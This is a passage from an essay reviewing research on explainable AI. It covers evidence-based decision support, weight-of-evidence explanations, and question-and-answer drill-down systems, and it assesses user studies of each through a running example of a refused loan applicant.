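The extra time matters in an emergency. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 35 medical providers, nearly all of them doctors, on 12 simulated cases of badly injured children. Providers listened to a report of about 90 seconds, then had 30 seconds to finish deciding whether the child needed a blood transfusion, brain surgery or other urgent treatment. In some cases they had no AI support. In others, an AI display summarised the findings as they came in. In the rest, the display also recommended for or against a transfusion and brain surgery after the report. A quarter of the recommendations were wrong.

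| Comparison | Odds of a correct decision | p |
|---|---|---|
| Information alone, compared with no support | 1.26 times as high | 0.33 |
| Information and recommendations, compared with no support | 1.80 times as high | 0.01 |
| Information and recommendations, compared with information alone | 1.44 times as high | 0.15 |

Decisions improved significantly when people saw information with recommendations, but not when they saw information alone. However, the two displays did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not establish that adding recommendations works better.

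Two further results cast doubt on whether the advice itself produced the improvement. Decisions were not significantly more accurate when the recommendation was right than when it was wrong (p = 0.47). In cases that ended with a recommendation, the answers providers settled on before it appeared were right 64% of the time, compared with 55% in cases with information alone, although the two displays had worked the same way until then. (The 64% excludes providers who changed a wrong answer after seeing a recommendation, but this happened only 16 times in 408 decisions.) Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that an unexpected recommendation made some doctors stop and think. That could explain how wrong advice might help, but not why answers were more accurate before any advice appeared.

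The study also does not directly test Miller's design. The display highlighted abnormal findings but did not sort them into evidence for and against each treatment, and a provider with two minutes to decide does not have the time that Miller thinks people need. The study does show a problem with leaving people to work out what the information means. One doctor, interviewed while the researchers were designing the display, said that a label such as "medium risk" would leave him asking whether the AI recommended the treatment.

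### Whether the design avoids the problem

If a tool makes no recommendation, its designers have no answer to justify and so have less reason to leave out unwelcome evidence. This is an advantage over one-sided explanations, and also over the two-sided explanations that language models write about an answer they have already given. But someone still has to choose which evidence to show. Miller himself lists selection among the features of human explanation that "all still apply" to his proposal.

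Suppose a loan officer uses the first lender's model as a source of evidence and makes the decision herself. The screen has room for one item on each side, so it shows the applicant's missed payment as evidence for refusal and her long employment as evidence for approval. Both items are accurate and the display looks balanced, but the officer does not learn that the postcode took off twice as many points as the missed payment. If she finds out that the missed payment was a bank's mistake, she may conclude that the model's score now supports approval, but it would still be −1.

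Weight-of-evidence explanations still have to be selective when there are many inputs. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest showing only the most important ones, for example those with a weight above 2 or below −2. Suppose one symptom has a weight of +2.2 and six others have −0.5 each. The total of −0.8 counts against the disease, but the user would see only the symptom that supports it. Showing the total as well would at least reveal that some evidence had been left out.

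The weights also depend on the alternative. Fever was evidence for the disease in the earlier example because 60% of people with the disease had a fever, compared with only 20% of people without it. If 80% of people with some rarer disease have a fever, the fever's weight in a comparison between the two diseases is log (0.6 / 0.8) = −0.29, which makes it evidence against the first disease. Similarly, changing the foil can remove the postcode from an explanation of the loan.

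Faithfulness is also still a problem. Most models estimate the probability of a disease given the symptoms, while weight of evidence needs the probability of the symptoms given the disease. If the model does not calculate this, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues fit another model to its predictions and take the weights from that. The evidence is then a post-hoc explanation and may not match the original model. The procedure gave good estimates in their test, but both models treated the inputs as independent, so the result may not carry over to a complex neural network.

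Designers can avoid the mismatch by making the evidence part of the calculation, as in the house-price model. *Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes a skin-lesion tool that does this by replacing the last layer of an image classifier with a weight-of-evidence calculation based on eight visual features. The tool performed about as well as the original classifier (80.6 against 80.3 on a standard scale out of 100). But the features in this version have no names. A doctor sees that "Feature 3" supports melanoma, along with some example images, and has to guess what the examples have in common. The doctor can therefore misunderstand the feature even when its weight is exactly right.

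Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, propose a network of arguments. Symptoms support or attack diagnoses, diagnoses support or attack treatments, and a formula turns the strengths of these links into a ranking. They describe explanations from the network as faithful by definition, because the network produces the ranking. This is true of the ranking, but they acknowledge that someone first has to build the network correctly, which remains the main obstacle. If a language model supplied the arguments, an explanation of the ranking would not show why the model had proposed those arguments and omitted others.

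Ranking the options may also bring back the problem the design was meant to solve. Yin and colleagues say the ranking is not a final decision. But Miller warned in an earlier paper that showing a probability for each option could make people fixate on the most likely one, and a ranking also shows them which option comes first.

People may care more about evidence they can check than about how a model works. Sporsem and colleagues spent 18 months following a Norwegian team that built a tool to predict cerebral palsy from videos of infants. Technical explanations of the model had not satisfied the clinicians, but they came to trust the tool when a simple graph let them examine its predictions and compare them with their own assessments. With three clinicians and nine infants, the study could not show whether their trust was justified or whether the tool would improve their decisions.

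Unlike these clinicians, the refused loan applicant is not weighing hypotheses. The lender has already decided, and she wants to know why. Miller accepts that purposes such as regulation still call for explanations of models. If a loan officer made the decision after looking at the evidence, explaining the model would no longer be enough, because the reasons would also include how the officer interpreted that evidence. The officer might be unable to report those reasons accurately, just as the shoppers could not say why they had chosen the stockings on the right.

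## Explanations that users can question

Any short answer to the refused applicant will leave out some of the reasons, but it does less harm if she can question it. Suppose the first lender tells her that it refused her because she recently missed a payment. If she asks whether a clean record would have been enough, the lender can change that entry, run its model again and tell her that her score would still have been −1. If she asks what else counted against her, the lender can let her "drill down", as designers call it, to the full list of points, which includes the postcode.

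The idea of letting users question explanations is older than today's AI models. Miller describes EDGE, a program Cawsey built in the early 1990s. It explained complex subjects in conversation, kept track of what the user seemed to know and handled interruptions. Cawsey tested it on only a few people and did not compare it with anything else.

### The spider and the beetle

Miller illustrates drill-down with an imaginary program that sorts pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies. A user asks why it labelled one picture a spider rather than a beetle. The program answers that the animal has eight legs, as spiders do, while beetles have six. The user asks how it knows the animal has eight legs, and it highlights the legs it counted. When the user asks how it knows that spiders have eight, it replies that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data were labelled "spider". The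 user objects that an octopus can have eight legs too, and the program replies that it only classifies arthropods.

The first answer gives a difference between two labels, and the answers to follow-up questions give the evidence in the picture, the source of the rule and a limit on what the program can do. Someone who stopped asking after the first answer would not realise that the program might label an octopus a spider.

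But a conversation can cover one factor in detail and still miss the others. All these questions are about the leg count, though in Miller's example spiders also differ from beetles in their eyes and lack of wings. The user never learns whether the program would still have chosen "spider" if the animal had six legs.

One reason to begin with a short answer is the dilution effect, which Miller also reviews. Tetlock and Boettger told people how many hours a week a student named David spent studying and asked them to predict his grades. Adding irrelevant facts about David made the predictions less extreme. The effect disappeared in a later study in which participants knew the facts had been chosen at random. People apparently assume that whatever they hear is relevant, so a long list can weaken the influence of the item that matters most. In contrast, Kulesza's small study found that the fullest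 explanations gave the best understanding, but users who start with a short answer can still get a full explanation if they keep asking.

### From a question to an answer

Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SIMXAI*, describe a system that answers questions about a model in three steps:

1. A language model reads the question and the earlier conversation, then picks one of 11 functions, such as one that looks for a change that would alter the output. If it lacks a detail that the function needs, it asks the user.
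2. The function runs and returns a result, such as a prediction for an altered case or a list of influential inputs.
3. The language model puts the result into words.

An ordinary chatbot skips the second step. If the applicant asked one whether a clean payment record would have got her the loan, it might say yes because that is plausible for loans in general. A system that reran the lender's model would report that she would still be refused. SIMXAI can also answer like an ordinary chatbot, because its language model decides whether a question needs a function and otherwise answers from its own knowledge. Unless the interface marks the difference, users may not know which kind of answer they are reading.

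Mistakes can occur at every step. SIMXAI picked the right function for 86% of single questions and for up to 96% of questions in longer conversations. Its wording matched the function's result 93.6% of the time in one test and 91.5% in another. Nguyen and colleagues call this faithfulness to the tool, and they warn that a reply can be faithful in this sense even when the tool's result is incomplete or misleading.

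Thirty laypeople also answered questions about a diabetes model using two systems with the same underlying explanations. They got 92.1% right with SIMXAI and 59.0% with TalkToModel, an older system that relies on a fixed grammar and can fail to track what a word like "it" refers to. So the usefulness of a drill-down system depends on how well it interprets the question, even when the right answer is available.

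### Dialogue compared with a static report

For drill-down to be worthwhile, people should learn more from asking questions than from reading everything at once. Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, using a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. One group read a report containing all the explanations. The other group clicked on questions from a fixed list and received answers in a chat window. Both groups predicted the model's outputs before seeing any explanations and again at the end.

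The groups started at about the same level, but the dialogue group did significantly better at the end (p = 0.004). Judging by the test statistic, a randomly chosen member of the dialogue group would outscore one from the report group about 65% of the time. The dialogue group had no extra information, and its members did not feel they understood the model any better.

The people who improved most asked more questions. They typically asked about the most important features first and then explored single features, while those who improved least often started with a single feature and stopped sooner. This may mean that asking questions in a good order helps, or just that attentive people ask more and learn more.

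The main result also has a weakness, because Mindlin and colleagues analysed only 107 of the 200 people they recruited. One filter removed anyone who justified an answer in the final test by citing an irrelevant feature that the researchers had planted. People gave these justifications after seeing the explanations, so the filter could have removed different kinds of people from the two groups. A preliminary experiment, *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026), found no significant difference between a chat assistant and fixed questions and answers on any of its three measures.

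Being able to ask questions can also make people trust an AI too much. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the advice. The others could also explore five explanation methods through a dashboard or one of three kinds of chat. One chat was partly hypothesis-driven and steered people towards the factors they had relied on in their first decision.

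| Support | Accuracy | Agreed with the AI | Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62% | 74% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 29% |
| Chat with buttons | 67% | 89% | 23% |
| Chat about the user's own factors | 64% | 85% | 26% |
| Free chat with GPT-4 | 63% | 89% | 11% |

Accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.059). The last column covers cases where the person was right at first and the AI disagreed. The AI made only three mistakes, so each person's score is imprecise, but all four kinds of explanation lowered the average significantly. The GPT-4 chat used the same explanation methods as the other chats and let people ask anything, yet its users were the least likely to keep a correct answer.

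The paper's tests do not support the abstract's claim that conversation improved understanding compared with the dashboard. On the one objective measure, which compared the features people relied on with SHAP's ranking, the GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the other groups that received explanations. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which exploring a system convinces people that they understand it better than they do.

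### Reading too much into an explanation

People also draw conclusions that an explanation does not support. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. Each person saw three explanations of one applicant's score:

- a SHAP list;
- the smallest changes that would have produced a better score;
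- a set of curves showing how the score would change if one input varied and the others stayed the same.

The researchers asked the same four questions about each of the three explanations. None contained the answers to all four, but the interviewees seldom noticed. Seven assumed that the factors in the smallest change were the most important in the original decision. The first lender's applicant shows why this is a mistake, since a higher income would have got her the loan even though her postcode counted against her far more. All nine interviewees also tried to rank the factors by the shape of the curves.

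Xuan and his co-authors call such explanations "leaky", because reading them correctly requires details that they hide. Seeing all three explanations together did not reliably help the interviewees, who tended to rely on a favourite and treat the others as confirmation. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation did not reliably help either. One person still believed that the smallest change showed which factors were important, even after reading a list that ranked them.

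The researchers concluded that a system must correct the mistaken inference as well as answer the question. Their Explanation Navigator first tells users why the displayed explanation cannot answer their question, then shows one that can. They tested it on 316 people, who saw either SHAP lists or curves. Some saw only the explanation and a brief note about it. The others had to ask a chatbot at least five questions about each of two sample applicants.

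Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants without the chatbot. For six of these, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". People recognised this at the following rates:

| | SHAP list | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot says what the explanation cannot show | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot also shows an explanation that can | 65.7% | 60.6% |

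People who used the full version of the chatbot became better at distinguishing questions that the explanation could answer from questions that it could not. Answering "cannot tell" more often would not account for this, because they also did better on the answerable questions, with accuracy on the SHAP lists rising from 67.6% to 80.4%.

This is good evidence that corrections help, but weaker evidence that conversation itself helps, because the chatbot groups spent about six minutes longer on the study and no group read the same corrections as plain text. Even with the full system, people missed more than a third of the unsupported inferences.

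People who saw a SHAP list rated it as significantly less detailed when a chatbot only pointed out the list's limits than when they had no chatbot. A company that chose its explanations by satisfaction ratings would therefore have a reason not to mention the limits.

### Other kinds of interaction

Some interactive explanations let users move through the reasoning step by step instead of asking questions. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), 125 students checked a language model's written solutions to school mathematics problems. One group read ordinary text, while the other three used interfaces with coloured quantities and buttons for moving through the steps.

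| Format | Judged the solution correctly | Found the faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% |

Students did significantly better on both measures with each of the three interactive formats than with ordinary text. However, nine of the ten solutions that each student saw were wrong, so a student who rejected every solution would have scored 90%, more than any group's average. The first column therefore cannot show whether students became better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The results for finding the faulty step are stronger evidence, since a student cannot locate an error just by being suspicious of every solution. The interfaces also changed the layout, so we cannot tell how much the interaction itself contributed. And a student who finds an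 error has checked the written argument, which may not be how the model reached its answer.

In an experiment on bird pictures, letting users test other cases on the model itself did not help them judge whether its answers were right. Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024), in *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always…*, asked 18 people, mostly graduate students in machine learning, whether a classifier had named a bird correctly, and collected 1,400 decisions. The classifier was wrong half the time. In the interactive version, users could choose which parts of the picture the classifier should use and see whether its answer changed.

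Accuracy was 73.6% with interaction and 72.7% without, not a significant difference. With interaction, people accepted 86.8% of right answers and 40.6% of wrong ones, a gap of 46 points, compared with 45 points without. Tests could even mislead people when the classifier repeated a wrong answer. They rejected the wrong answer only 52.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% when the classifier switched to the right one. A model that gives the same answer again can seem more trustworthy, even though it may be repeating a mistake.

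### The limits of asking

Drill-down helps only people who ask questions, and most of these experiments encouraged or required participants to ask. The applicant has no particular reason to ask about her postcode. Most of the law students who could question explanations of the biased bail program distrusted the program, but someone who did not suspect racial bias might never have asked about race. A user can ask an open question such as "What else mattered?" without suspecting anything, so a system could offer it as a button beside every answer.

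Too many options can also overwhelm people. Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, showed 24 people explanations of a bird classifier. Half said a slider for hiding less important details made the explanations less overwhelming. But half felt overwhelmed when they could edit the bird in the picture and watch the explanation change. Each picture had 64 possible versions, and several parts of the explanation could change at once. Even so, six people used the edits to clear up confusion about the original explanation.

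Follow-up answers also have the same faults as the method that produced the first explanation. Suppose the lender explains its decisions using a simplified copy of its model that ignores postcodes. The copy attributes the rejection to the missed payment and, when the applicant asks, predicts that she would have got the loan with a clean record. Its answers are consistent with one another but wrong about the real model. A language model that explains itself has a similar problem, because its first explanation becomes part of the input for its next answer, and it may just give an answer that fits that explanation.

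Users therefore need to put at least some of their questions to the model that made the decision. A chatbot user can do this by starting a new conversation and repeating her question without the detail she suspects influenced the answer, such as her own guess. She may need several attempts, since a language model's answers can vary by chance.

### What a system should volunteer

Xuan and colleagues recommend pointing out an explanation's limits when a question makes them relevant, because a full list of limits would burden the reader. Panigrahi and colleagues similarly recommend choosing carefully what users see before they interact. Both suggestions are sensible for most details, but they leave a gap for people who never ask. The first answer should at least include what a user needs to know to avoid acting on a false belief:

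- whether changing the factor it cites would have been enough to change the output;
- any other factor that was decisive;
- what the explanation compares the case with;
- whether the answer comes from running the model, from a simplified copy or from a language model's own account.

The first lender could write a short explanation: "When we compared you with a typical applicant, your postcode decided this refusal. Your missed payment also lowered your score, but we would have refused the loan even without it. We checked both points by rerunning the model."
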